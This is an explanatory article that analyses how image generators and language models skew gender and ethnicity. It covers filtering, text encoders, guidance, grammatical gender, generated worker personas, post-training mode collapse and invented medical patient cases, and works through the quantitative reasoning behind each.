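LAION is a filtered set of web images, each paired with the description that the website owner had attached to it. Its creators used CLIP to score how well each description fitted its picture, and discarded pairs that scored below a threshold. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, repeated this filtering on 12.8 million pairs from a similar collection, keeping the best-scoring 30%.

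Hong and colleagues used a commercial face-analysis program to label a sample of the pictures. Among about 11,000 with a single face, the share of women fell from about 41% before filtering to 38% afterwards. The filter was especially likely to remove older women and younger men, as well as pictures whose descriptions mentioned LGBTQ identities. The researchers call it exclusion amplification when a filter removes a larger share of groups that were already scarce. But faces that CLIP associated with Black people passed the filter more often than those it associated with white people.

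Other filters can favour women. Stability AI pre-trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures chosen by a program that predicts how attractive people will find an image. Taylor and colleagues found that pictures with captions mentioning women were more likely than chance to score in the program's top range, while those mentioning men or LGBTQ people were less likely. Filtering this way could increase the proportion of women in the data without adding any pictures of women engineers.

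To measure the effect of a filter more directly, OpenAI trained two otherwise identical versions of an earlier image model, one on the full dataset and one on the same dataset with violent and sexual images removed. According to *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, the prompt "a ceo" produced more men than women in the first model and almost only men in the second. The filters had cut the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggested that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the filters might also be biased.

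If both words had started out equally common, those cuts would have reduced the share of "woman" only from 50% to about 48%. A shift that small can't by itself explain the near-disappearance of women CEOs. The loss may have been greater for some kinds of picture, or another part of the system may have magnified it.

OpenAI corrected for the filters by giving some of the surviving pictures more weight in training. Its example is a collection with equal numbers of cats and dogs. If a filter removes half the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, two-thirds of the remaining animals are cats. Counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real pictures, a classifier estimated how much more likely each one was to appear in the unfiltered collection than in the filtered one, and that ratio became its weight.

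These weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. They undo only the filters' effect and leave the imbalances of the original collection in place. In the *Stable Bias* audit, DALL-E 2 still underrepresented women more than either version of Stable Diffusion did.

### The text encoder

A text encoder turns an image model's prompt into a list of numbers. If the lists for "nurse" and "woman nurse" are very close, the model gets almost the same instruction for both. In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) proved a limit on how far the resulting pictures can differ. They assumed that changing the encoded prompt by a distance *d* changes the model's denoising prediction by at most *L* × *d*. If the two encoded prompts are no more than ε/(*L*√*T*) apart, where *T* is the length of the denoising process, the probability that the model's output falls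 in any given set of pictures differs by at most ε between the two prompts.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the model always draws a woman for "woman nurse". Then at least 95% of its pictures for "nurse" must also show women, even though that prompt doesn't mention gender.

Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that real encoders may not place the two prompts so close together, so they also trained a new diffusion model on balanced pictures of nurses, philosophers and people in general. In the encoded prompts, however, "nurse" was closer to "woman" and "philosopher" was closer to "man". The model drew mostly female nurses and mostly male philosophers, but roughly equal numbers of men and women for "person", so a skewed encoder can produce skewed pictures even when the training data is balanced.

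The text encoders in use separate occupations by gender. *MoESD* (2024) plotted encoded occupation prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 and found a clear boundary between those skewed towards men and those skewed towards women. *FAIRT2V* (2026) reports similar clusters in an encoder used by video generators and concludes that the encoder is the main source of demographic bias in these systems. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which compares the encoder's associations with the gender split in videos of four occupations.

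The newer model FLUX.1-dev has two text encoders, CLIP and T5. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that changing only the CLIP embeddings is enough to steer the gender and race of the people in the model's images. This makes CLIP a convenient place to correct a skew, but it doesn't prove that the skew began there.

The encoder's associations also come from data. Girrbach and colleagues tested versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M and found that the gender balance of the training pictures explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the strength of CLIP's gender associations, depending on the test images. An image model that uses CLIP can therefore inherit a skew from both its own training pictures and CLIP's.

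CLIP can also distort the evaluation of finished models. Developers often use it to score how well pictures match their prompts, and Kuchlous and colleagues show that CLIP's associations can lower the scores of a model with balanced output. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version may therefore choose a more skewed one.

### Guidance and variety

Most diffusion models use a technique called classifier-free guidance to make pictures follow their prompts more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, train the model with some of the descriptions removed, so that it learns to predict the noise in a picture both with and without a prompt. At each step of generation, the program combines the two predictions:

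guided prediction = (1 + *w*) × prediction with the prompt − *w* × prediction without it.

When *w* is zero, the program uses the ordinary prediction for the prompt. Raising *w* pushes the picture further in the direction that the prompt shifts the prediction. In theory, this resembles multiplying each picture's probability by p(prompt | picture) raised to the power *w*, where p(prompt | picture) is the chance that someone who saw the picture would describe it with that prompt. Pictures that are easy to recognise as examples of the prompt become more common, and unusual ones become rarer.

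A simplified example shows how guidance can increase a skew. Suppose that 80% of a model's pictures of nurses show women when *w* is zero, and that its pictures in general are half women and half men. A picture of a woman is then four times as likely as a picture of a man to show a nurse. If gender were the only clue to whether a picture shows a nurse, setting *w* to 1 would multiply the original odds of 4 to 1 by 4, giving 16 to 1, or 94% women. Setting it to 2 would give 64 to 1, or 98%. Actual guidance only approximates this rule.

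Developers accept some loss of variety because the individual pictures look better. *Diffusion Models without Classifier-free Guidance* (2025) illustrates the trade-off with a two-dimensional distribution, where guidance removes poor outliers but pulls the rest of the samples towards the centre.

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied such settings without retraining the models. In small models trained on coloured digits or on faces with a built-in link between age and gender, skew increased with guidance strength, from less than in the training data at low settings to more at high ones. They did not test guidance on Stable Diffusion, so the size of its effect on pictures of occupations remains uncertain.

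One experiment varied the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 2.1 between 6 and 250 for the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". The share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% with more steps. Picture quality stopped improving early on, but the skew kept growing. This complicates any measurement of amplification, because the same trained model can seem to reduce or amplify a skew depending on its settings. Some of the amplification left unexplained in Seshadri and colleagues' study could therefore come from the settings they used.

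### The latent space of newer models

Many image models work in a latent space, a compressed numerical representation of pictures, before converting the result into pixels. In *T2IBias*, Sufian, Distante and colleagues (2025) conclude that five popular open models encode stereotypes in this space. They used each model to generate 100 pictures for each of ten professions, and nine people of varied backgrounds labelled the results. Nearly all the nurses and caregivers were women. Every CEO from Qwen-Image and Kandinsky 3.0 was a man, as were 97% of those from FLUX.1-dev.

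Sufian and colleagues acknowledge that they examined finished pictures, so their study can't show whether a skew arises in the latent space, the text encoder or the sampling settings. It is better evidence of how much current models differ. In Qwen-Image's pictures, between 95% and 99% of people were East Asian in every profession except politics, where 98% were white. Most people in Kandinsky's pictures were white, but 75% of its caregivers were Black.

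A general association between men and high status can't explain all of these results. In this study, almost all of FLUX.1-dev's CEOs were men, but in Vandewiele and colleagues' count, most of its hospital directors were women. Tracing either result to its source would require the kind of access to training data that LAION provides.

### Grammatical gender in nine languages

English can leave a lawyer's gender open, but many languages can't do so easily. German has "Jurist" for a male lawyer and "Juristin" for a female one, and traditionally uses the masculine form when the person's gender is unknown, a convention called the generic masculine. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested how such differences affect generated pictures. They translated prompts for 150 occupations and 20 adjectives into eight languages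 besides English, had native speakers check the translations, and generated more than 1.8 million pictures with five multilingual models.

Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have gendered nouns for occupations. English and Japanese have only gendered pronouns, and Korean and Chinese have no grammatical gender. Friedrich and colleagues measured skew as the average distance from an even split, as Gupta and Brown's stereotype score does. A coin tossed 100 times per prompt would be about 4 points off on average. Every model showed a substantial skew in every language it officially supported. The "magnifies" in the title refers to this distance from an even split, as the study did not compare the pictures with the training data or the workforce.

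The skew varied by language, but not consistently with whether the language had gendered nouns. Switching from French to Spanish considerably increased the skew in one model, MultiFusion, although both languages have masculine and feminine nouns for occupations. Languages without gendered nouns also produced strong skews.

Individual pictures nevertheless changed with the grammar. With the same starting noise, the English prompt for a lawyer produced a woman and the masculine nouns in other languages produced a man. Alexander Fraser, one of the researchers, says in TU Darmstadt's *Text-to-image generators reproduce and magnify role stereotypes* (2025) that language structures considerably influence the balance of the pictures. This is compatible with the averages, which measure how far the pictures are from an even split but not in which direction. If a masculine noun changes an occupation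 from 70% women to 30%, the pictures are still 20 points from an even split. Grammatical gender could therefore shift many pictures towards men without clearly changing the average.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried avoiding gendered nouns. Some German writers include everyone by putting an asterisk between the masculine stem and the feminine ending, as in "Jurist*in". Using this form reduced the skew slightly, and in individual examples it could change the pictured person from a man to a woman, but usually not the reverse. This is probably because the encoder splits the word into the stem, the asterisk and the feminine ending "-in", and the asterisk has little effect, so the result is close to "Juristin".

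Describing the job instead of naming it, as in "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", also reduced the skew in most cases but never eliminated it. In German, it reduced the skew slightly less than the asterisk did. The pictures also showed more people at work in detailed surroundings and fewer close portraits. MultiFusion typically needed 122 attempts to produce 100 visible faces from these descriptions, compared with 109 from the job titles.

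Feminine nouns, by contrast, produced almost only women, even in occupations that the models otherwise drew as male. The models therefore draw women in these jobs reliably only when the prompt states the gender, as most captions for LAION's female mechanics did.

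## One and a half million invented workers

A written profile can state an invented worker's gender and ethnicity, so an auditor doesn't have to infer them from a face. For *Race and Gender in LLM-Generated Personas*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four language models write such profiles for 41 American occupations. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 from China and Mistral-medium from France. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Generating the Modal Worker*.

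Each prompt had the form "Generate a profile for: nurse in the United States" and required a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and a biography. Designers call such a profile a persona and use it to represent the people they are designing for. Each request used a separate session, so a model couldn't adjust one nurse's profile to balance earlier ones, and the prompt included no instruction to vary the profiles. The baseline was the Bureau of Labor Statistics' workforce figures for 2023.

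The paper reports a total of over 1.5 million personas, but it also reports 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 per occupation from DeepSeek, which comes to about 1.27 million. Either total is ample, since the margin of error for a share is at most 1 percentage point with 10,000 personas and about 3 with 1,000. The main uncertainty comes from the single prompt wording and the choice of 41 occupations.

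### One gender per occupation

To measure variety within an occupation, van der Linden and colleagues used entropy, a standard measure of how unpredictable a draw from a group is. If women's share is *p*, the entropy is

−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

About 46% of American doctors are women. The two terms of the entropy are 0.46 × 1.12 = 0.515 and 0.54 × 0.89 = 0.480, which add up to 0.995, almost the maximum of 1. If every doctor had the same gender, the entropy would be 0. A split of 90 to 10 still scores 0.47, so a score near 0 means that almost everyone has the same gender.

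For the typical occupation, the models produced one gender nearly every time. Van der Linden and colleagues call this modal generation, after the mode, the most common value in a set. The model repeatedly returns its most typical doctor instead of a range of doctors. Ethnicity varied more from model to model but was still more concentrated than in the real workforce.

Models also overuse certain names in fiction. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages. With an ordinary prompt, two characters drawn at random from one model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. Names such as Elara and Elias appear far more often than they do in human writing.

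### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

Entropy ignores direction. A thousand male engineers and a thousand female engineers both score 0. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore also fitted a curve that relates each group's share of the personas to its share of the real workforce. A model might add women to every occupation by a similar amount, which is a uniform shift. Or it might make male occupations more male and female ones more female, which is stereotype exaggeration. The curve has the form

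ln(*m* / (1 − *m*)) = *a* + *b* × (*r* − *r*₀),

where *m* is women's share of the personas in an occupation, *r* is their real share, and *r*₀ is the median real share across the 41 occupations, about 36%. In an occupation at the median, the last term is zero, so *a* alone determines the share of women. With all four models pooled, *a* is −0.85, which converts to 30% women. That is 6.1 percentage points too few.

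The slope *b* measures exaggeration. Accurate personas would give a slope of about 4 near the median, but the pooled slope is 13.3. On that curve, an occupation that is 10% women in reality is 1% women among the personas, and one that is 60% women becomes 91%. The paper's summary scale classes this exaggeration as small, which understates it.

### Too many women or too few?

Women are modestly over-represented on average across occupations, yet the pooled curve shows a shortfall. In the models' separate curves, GPT-4 over-represents women by 10.7 points at the median occupation, DeepSeek by 9.1 and Mistral by 6.9, while Gemini under-represents them by 7.6. The simple average of those four figures is a surplus of nearly 5 points, which makes the pooled shortfall harder to explain.

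The average across occupations counts every occupation equally, including engineers and software developers, whom the models made female far more often than they are in the real workforce. The regression figure is the height of a curve at a single point. When most occupations come out almost all male or almost all female, the curve has to rise steeply somewhere, and here it does so close to the median. DeepSeek's curve rises from 5% women for an occupation that is really 26% women to 93% for one that is really 46% women. A few occupations in the middle can therefore determine whether the curve is too high or too low at 36%.

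The fitting method also matters. The main results come from a robust regression, which gives less weight to occupations far from the curve, and so probably to those in which the models turned a male majority into a female one. In the ordinary fits, given in an appendix, all four models are above 36%: GPT-4 at 47%, Mistral and DeepSeek at 46%, and Gemini at 37%. Gemini's negative sign, and probably the pooled one, therefore depends on how the method treats outliers. The margins of error on the ordinary fits all include 36%, though only just for GPT-4, so the evidence for a uniform shift in either direction is weak.

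The finding of exaggeration is more robust. Even in the ordinary fits, the curves for GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek are about twice as steep as accurate ones would be, though Gemini's is not.

The models also reversed the real majority in 27 of the 164 pairings of an occupation with a model. Later models do this too, generating mostly female CEOs in Zheng and colleagues' study. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026), which audited personas generated by 12 models, found that bias rose and fell from one version to the next.

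### Hispanic housekeepers and missing Black workers

All four models made nearly every housekeeper Hispanic, a share about 48 percentage points above the real one. On average across the 41 occupations, the models over-represented Hispanic workers by 17 points and Asian workers by 12, and under-represented white workers by 31 and Black workers by 9.

Nine points is much less than 31, but Black workers start from a much lower share. In the median occupation, they make up about 11% of real workers but only 0.3% of the personas on the pooled curve. They remain visible in only a few roles, such as GPT-4's security guards and bus drivers. In the regression, this counts as stereotype reduction because the curve for Black workers is too flat. That label is misleading here, since the differences between occupations shrink only because Black workers are missing from nearly all of them.

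The shortfall of white workers is partly due to how workers are counted. In the Bureau's figures, a worker who is both white and Hispanic counts towards both totals. The models could give a persona several labels but did so less than 1% of the time, and a persona labelled only Hispanic doesn't count as white. The four average differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, which is roughly the size of the double counting. Without the double counting, the white shortfall would be nearer 20 points than 31.

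The same overlap affects the finding that the models produced almost no multiracial people. Van der Linden and colleagues report a gap of 10 to 40 points, depending on the occupation, but their baseline consists largely of Hispanic workers who also report a race. The Bureau's occupation tables don't separately count people who are, for example, both Black and white, so the audit can't show by how much the models under-represent them.

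Some of the largest errors each occur in only one model. Mistral over-represented Hispanic people by 90 percentage points among nurses and Asian people by 87 points among biologists. DeepSeek over-represented Asian people by 82 points among librarians. These extreme cases raise the average for Asian workers, but at the median occupation every model except Gemini slightly under-represents them.

A design team that switched providers could therefore get a very different set of nurses from the same prompt.

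### Do the models only report base rates?

One defence of the models is that they describe the labour market as it is, so any fault lies with the market. The best version of this defence relies on the fact that each request is for one worker. If 80% of engineers are men, always guessing "man" for an unknown engineer will be right 80% of the time, while guessing in proportion to the real shares will be right only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority answer is therefore the best single guess, and no individual profile of a male engineer is false. The models' majority also matched the real one in 137 of the 164 pairings, and they ranked occupations by salary in much the same order as the Bureau.

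The base rate in this example is 80% men, but the model returns close to 100%. Ten thousand profiles of male engineers each match the majority, but together they misrepresent a population in which 2,000 of every 10,000 engineers are women. A company that tests a product on those personas will have no women in its test. A model that reported base rates would also have an entropy close to the workforce's, but the measured entropy was close to zero in the typical occupation.

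The results only partly fit a weaker defence, that the models generate the most common kind of worker in each occupation. This could explain why Black workers nearly vanish, since they are rarely the largest group in an occupation. But it would also predict male engineers and white nurses, librarians and biologists, and the models often produced something else. It doesn't explain pay either. In occupations with pay figures for both men and women, men earn a median of about $7,000 a year more, while the median gap among the invented workers was zero.

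There is some evidence that models follow people's beliefs about occupations more closely than employment statistics. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) reported this for four models from early 2023, which had to decide whom "he" or "she" referred to in ambiguous sentences. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Chen, Zhan and colleagues tested it with fiction by asking ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given occupation. They collected 75 stories from each model for each of 106 occupations and used software to infer the characters' gender from their names.

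Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, and men in only 5. Chen and colleagues ranked the occupations from most male to most female and compared the order with the Bureau's figures and with older ratings of how masculine people thought each occupation was. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For all ten models, tau was higher for the ratings than for the Bureau's figures, by 0.03 to 0.12.

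This advantage is small, and the data may have favoured it. The ratings treat "writer" and "author" as separate occupations, but the Bureau combines them, and a coarser list has less chance of matching a detailed ranking. The study is better evidence that adding women leaves the order of occupations largely intact. Including more women doesn't guarantee better portrayals either. *More of the Same* (2025) found that models described women and men in the same occupation in stereotypically different words, so a higher share of women can produce more of those descriptions.

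The prompt is ambiguous, because "a profile" of an engineer could mean a typical engineer or any engineer. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest comparing "a typical engineer" with "a random engineer", but they did not run that test, and the providers have since retired some of the models.

### How preference training could sharpen a majority

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a large body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and preference training, in which people compare answers and developers make the preferred kind more likely.

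*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that preference training makes a model's outputs less varied because people like familiar text. In 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, the raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model gave it a higher probability.

A short calculation shows what this does to a model. Suppose a set of answers are equally good, and the reward for each rises by α times the logarithm of its base probability *p*. Developers normally penalise the model for moving away from the base model, and β is the strength of that penalty. The best trade-off multiplies each base probability by *e* raised to the power of reward/β. Here that factor is *p* raised to the power α/β, so

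new probability ∝ *p* × *p*^(α/β) = *p*^(1 + α/β).

If α equals β, the exponent is 2 and training squares every probability. A base model that makes 70% of engineers men and 30% women would get 0.7² = 0.49 and 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.58, makes them add up to 1 again and gives about 84% men and 16% women. An exponent of 4 gives 97% men and an exponent of 8 gives 99.9%. This can happen even if no rater prefers men, as long as raters slightly prefer whatever is typical.

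Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the base model. They calculated those values with a particular rating scale and each answer's probability per token, so the estimates confirm the direction of the effect but do not give the exponent for any real chatbot.

Temperature, a sampling setting, can have a similar effect. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/temperature and rescales the results. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, and a temperature of ½ squares the probabilities before rescaling. Van der Linden and colleagues kept each provider's default, so temperature may have affected some of the four models more than others.

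Squaring the probabilities of single tokens has a different effect from squaring those of whole answers, however. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) has a numerical example that carries over to personas. Suppose a model makes 60% of engineers men and 40% women. It gives 90% of the men one stock biography and the rest another, while the women split evenly between two biographies. A temperature of ½ cuts the women's share from 40% to 31% when the model chooses the gender. Squaring the probabilities of the complete profiles cuts it to 21%, because each woman's profile is less likely than the men's stock profile. A preference for typical answers can thus reduce a group's share simply because the model describes its members in more varied ways.

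### Evidence from models before and after post-training

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told GPT-4o to answer A with 70% probability and B with 30%. It answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered only B.

They also compared three small open models with their base versions. The score is the distance between a model's answers and the target, so 0 is a perfect match. For the 70/30 target, a model that always gave the majority answer would score 0.30, and one that squared the probabilities would score about 0.14.

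| Model | 70/30 target, base | 70/30 target, post-trained | Five targets, base | Five targets, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

After post-training, Mistral and Qwen went well past the level that squaring would give and scored the same as a model that always gives the majority answer. Llama moved the other way and nearly matched this target, although it got worse on average across all five targets.

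OLMo-2 allows a finer comparison because its developers released the model at every stage of its training. Its average distance from the same five targets was 0.24 for the base model, 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after preference training and 0.44 after a last stage of reinforcement learning. Additional training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen with extra training on code, but without instruction tuning, scored 0.17, slightly closer to the targets than its base model.

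Raters' taste for the familiar can't be the whole cause, since OLMo-2 had already got worse before preference training began, and Mistral's developers say their model had only supervised fine-tuning. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) offers an explanation that fits both cases. Example answers often cover a narrower range than the base model's training text, so a model that learns them closely produces a narrower range of output. Diversity fell as the number of examples grew. Larger post-trained models were less diverse than smaller ones, but larger base models were not.

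Preference training doesn't have to concentrate outputs, either. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that the result depends on the reward, the base model and the human distribution used for comparison.

Raising the temperature when the model generates text does little to restore the lost variety. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o's preferred answer was over a million times as likely as the next one. Returning to a 70/30 split would then take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

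These experiments used letters, numbers and coin tosses, so they show that post-training can produce modal generation, but not that it produced van der Linden and colleagues' workers. Testing that would require giving the same persona prompts to a base model and its post-trained version. Chen and colleagues came close to this test when they gave their story prompts to GPT-2 XL, which predates most of these methods. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories, the reverse of the pattern in the newer models. But GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training.

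### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Raising a set of probabilities to a power never changes their order. If a base model generates the gender first and makes men more likely, squaring the probabilities at that step will increase the share of men. Squaring the probabilities of whole profiles can reverse a majority, but only if the majority's profiles are more varied than the minority's. Suppose 60% of engineers are men, spread evenly over ten biographies, and 40% are women who all share one. Squaring gives the men 10 × 0.06² = 0.036 and the women 0.4² = 0.16, so women become 82% of the engineers.

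Some of the 27 reversed majorities could have arisen this way, but there are other plausible causes. The fine-tuning examples may have included many women, raters may have favored responses that did, or developers may have tuned for diversity on purpose, as Google did with Gemini's images.

A push towards women combined with sharpening could produce much of the audit's pattern. Suppose training doubles the odds that any worker is a woman and then squares them. An occupation that starts at 40% women ends at 64%, and one that starts at 10% ends at 5%. In the audit, the models over-represented women among engineers and software developers, and men among truck drivers, electricians and construction workers. Nobody has tested this explanation on the four models, and it doesn't explain why Mistral's nurses are Hispanic.

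If a model tends to repeat one answer, banning that answer may only lead it to repeat another. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls. When they told it not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls. Mozo Quesada and colleagues saw the same with names. Banning lists of names shifted the repetition to new ones, and the share of names that belong to real people fell by more than half.

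Asking for a whole distribution works better. When Zhang and colleagues asked for a US state, models kept returning the same few, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for the states together with their probabilities, the probabilities, averaged across its answers, came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Mozo Quesada and colleagues had models propose several sets of names with probabilities, and a program then favoured names that had come up less often. The chance that two characters shared a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%. But the program needed a running count of the names already used, and a user who asks for a single engineer doesn't have one.

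## Invented patients and real differences between groups

Medical teachers use short written cases, called vignettes, to train students to reason from symptoms to a diagnosis. A vignette usually opens with the patient's age and sex and, in the United States, often race. Many teachers now have language models write them. *Generation of Case-Based Materials Using Large Language Models in Health Professions Education* (Zouakia, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 72 studies of such material, all but five from 2024 or later.

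Labour statistics partly reflect who got hired, so there are good reasons not to copy them when inventing workers. With invented patients, however, a model that ignored differences between groups would mislead students, because many diseases really are more common in one group as a result of biology, exposure or living conditions. An accurate set of patients therefore has to reflect these differences, and the difficulty is getting their size right.

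### GPT-4's teaching cases

In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write cases of 18 diseases. Some, such as COVID-19 and colon cancer, affect demographic groups at similar rates. Multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis have known biological associations, while tuberculosis and hepatitis B have real or perceived links with geography or poverty. For every disease, they ran ten prompts 100 times each, all asking for the patient's demographic details, and compared the results with published estimates for the United States.

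The most striking result was for sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs. GPT-4 made 966 of 1,000 patients Black and 810 of them Black women. Black people and women do have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but not nearly enough to produce those numbers. Among cases that stated a gender, women made up 97% of the rheumatoid arthritis patients and 96% of those with multiple sclerosis. Both diseases are more common in women, and GPT-4 exaggerated the difference. Hispanic and Asian patients were generally too rare, except in hepatitis B and tuberculosis, where they were too common.

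### From risk to the share of patients

Suppose a disease is three times as common in one group as in everyone else, and the group is 13% of the population. If the disease affects 3% of the group and 1% of the others, a town of 10,000 people would have 39 patients among the 1,300 people in the group and 87 among the 8,700 outside it. The group would make up 39/126, or about 31%, of the patients. A model that always picks the higher-risk group would show nearly 100%.

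In general, if a group makes up a fraction *g* of the population and has *r* times the risk of everyone else, its share of the patients is

*rg* / (*rg* + 1 − *g*).

In GPT-4's sarcoidosis cases, 97% of the patients belonged to a group that makes up 13% of the population. Real patients would match that share only if members of the group had more than 200 times the risk of other people.

The error is to confuse who is at higher risk with who the patients are. Statisticians call this the confusion of the inverse, which means mixing up the chance that a member of the group has the disease (3% in the example) with the chance that someone with the disease belongs to the group (31%). People often make this mistake because they forget how small the group is, which psychologists call base-rate neglect.

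It differs from the modal generation that van der Linden and colleagues found among invented workers. In the example, 69% of patients are outside the higher-risk group, so a model that always returned the most common kind of patient would never return a member of that group. A model that returns the higher-risk patient reflects what sets the disease apart, much as "ducks lay eggs" describes what sets ducks apart. "Sarcoidosis affects Black women" sounds true in the same way, but it doesn't indicate how many patients are Black women.

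### Newer models

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with two reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which produce intermediate text before the answer. The models generated 36,000 cases, and this time the prompts specified a US population. The table shows the number of diseases for which the share of at least one race, or of women and men, differed from the published figure by more than 20 percentage points. The last column gives the median error in the share of Black patients.

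| Model | Race wrong by over 20 points | Gender wrong by over 20 points | Median excess of Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 diseases | 12 of 18 | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 points |

The GPT-4 figures come from the older study, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the excess of Black patients clearly did not shrink. Docking and colleagues also read DeepSeek-R1's intermediate text for 20 cases. The reasons given there for the choice of patient were phrases such as "more prevalent in", with no figures, which is consistent with the confusion of the inverse. Twenty cases are too few to establish the cause, and intermediate text doesn't always reveal what determined an answer.

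Docking and colleagues offer the more charitable explanation that the models write prototypical cases instead of a representative sample. Textbook authors do this too, because beginners have to learn the classic picture of a disease first. As with the invented engineers, this reasoning can justify a single case but not a whole course built from such cases.

### Errors with no real difference behind them

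Some of the distortions appear where the real groups hardly differ, so they can't be exaggerations of a real difference. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, GPT-4 wrote mostly about men. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) found the same for heart and circulatory disease. Of the heart failure patients GPT-4 invented, 90% were men, compared with about 50% of real patients. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of 15 conditions, by 30 points on average. The later GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions, by 19 points on average, and women in the other four.

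The true gap may be even larger for some medical conditions. Disease statistics mostly count diagnosed patients, and Krieger and colleagues note that doctors sometimes mistake women's heart symptoms for anxiety. A baseline built from diagnoses would then contain too few women.

Different models also err in different directions. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared cases from three Chinese models with national surveys. Ethnic minorities are 11.6% of China's hepatitis B patients, but they made up 27% of Qwen's cases, 1.1% of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's. Men made up 79% of Ernie's hypertension cases, although most real patients are women.

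For *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) asked GPT-4-mini for British patients and did not specify a disease. The 250 patients it returned had only nine different full names among them. Of these patients, 186 were named John, 92.8% were men, and none was under 25 or over 56. The researchers compared the ages with the census, but people who need medical care are older on average than the general population, so the lack of elderly patients is a bigger fault than that comparison suggests.

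### Asking for the right distribution

Zack and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. Asking GPT-4 to consider how common the disease is in each group barely changed the results. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Andrew and Montalbano (2025) tested GPT-3.5 in 2024 on five inherited conditions that textbooks associate with particular groups. They requested cases of each condition, asked how often it occurs outside the associated group, and then requested more cases "given the above information". The first 20 sickle cell patients were all African American, but only 25% of the next 20 were. Zouakia and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that changing the prompt can change the distribution of patients without making it match the epidemiology.

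Andrew and Montalbano compared the share of invented patients in each group with the rate of disease within that group, which are different quantities. Their figures allow a proper comparison for sickle cell disease, which they report in 1 in 350 African American newborns and 1 in 2,070 newborns overall. If about 14% of American newborns are Black, then 0.14 × 2,070/350, or 83%, of those with the disease are Black. The share of Black patients was 17 points too high in the original cases and 58 points too low in the later ones. The follow-up question made the match worse, perhaps because it drew attention to patients outside the usual group.

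More recent models still get the racial distribution of patients wrong when told to follow the epidemiology. Xing and Gouliev (2026), in *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, gave this instruction to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 and Grok 3, and collected 100 cases of each of ten diseases from each model. All 50 sets differed significantly from the real racial distribution. The average chi-square statistic, which measures the mismatch, ranged from 152 for GPT-4.1 to 211 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Correct random sampling from five racial categories would average about 4.

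A likely reason is that the model writes each case separately. To make 31% of the patients Black, it has to choose a Black patient with 31% probability each time, and Jang and colleagues showed that GPT-4o handles even a 70/30 choice badly. A program can make the choice instead. *DualAlign* (2025) draws an Alzheimer's patient's age, sex and race at random from national figures, then has a language model write the clinical notes.

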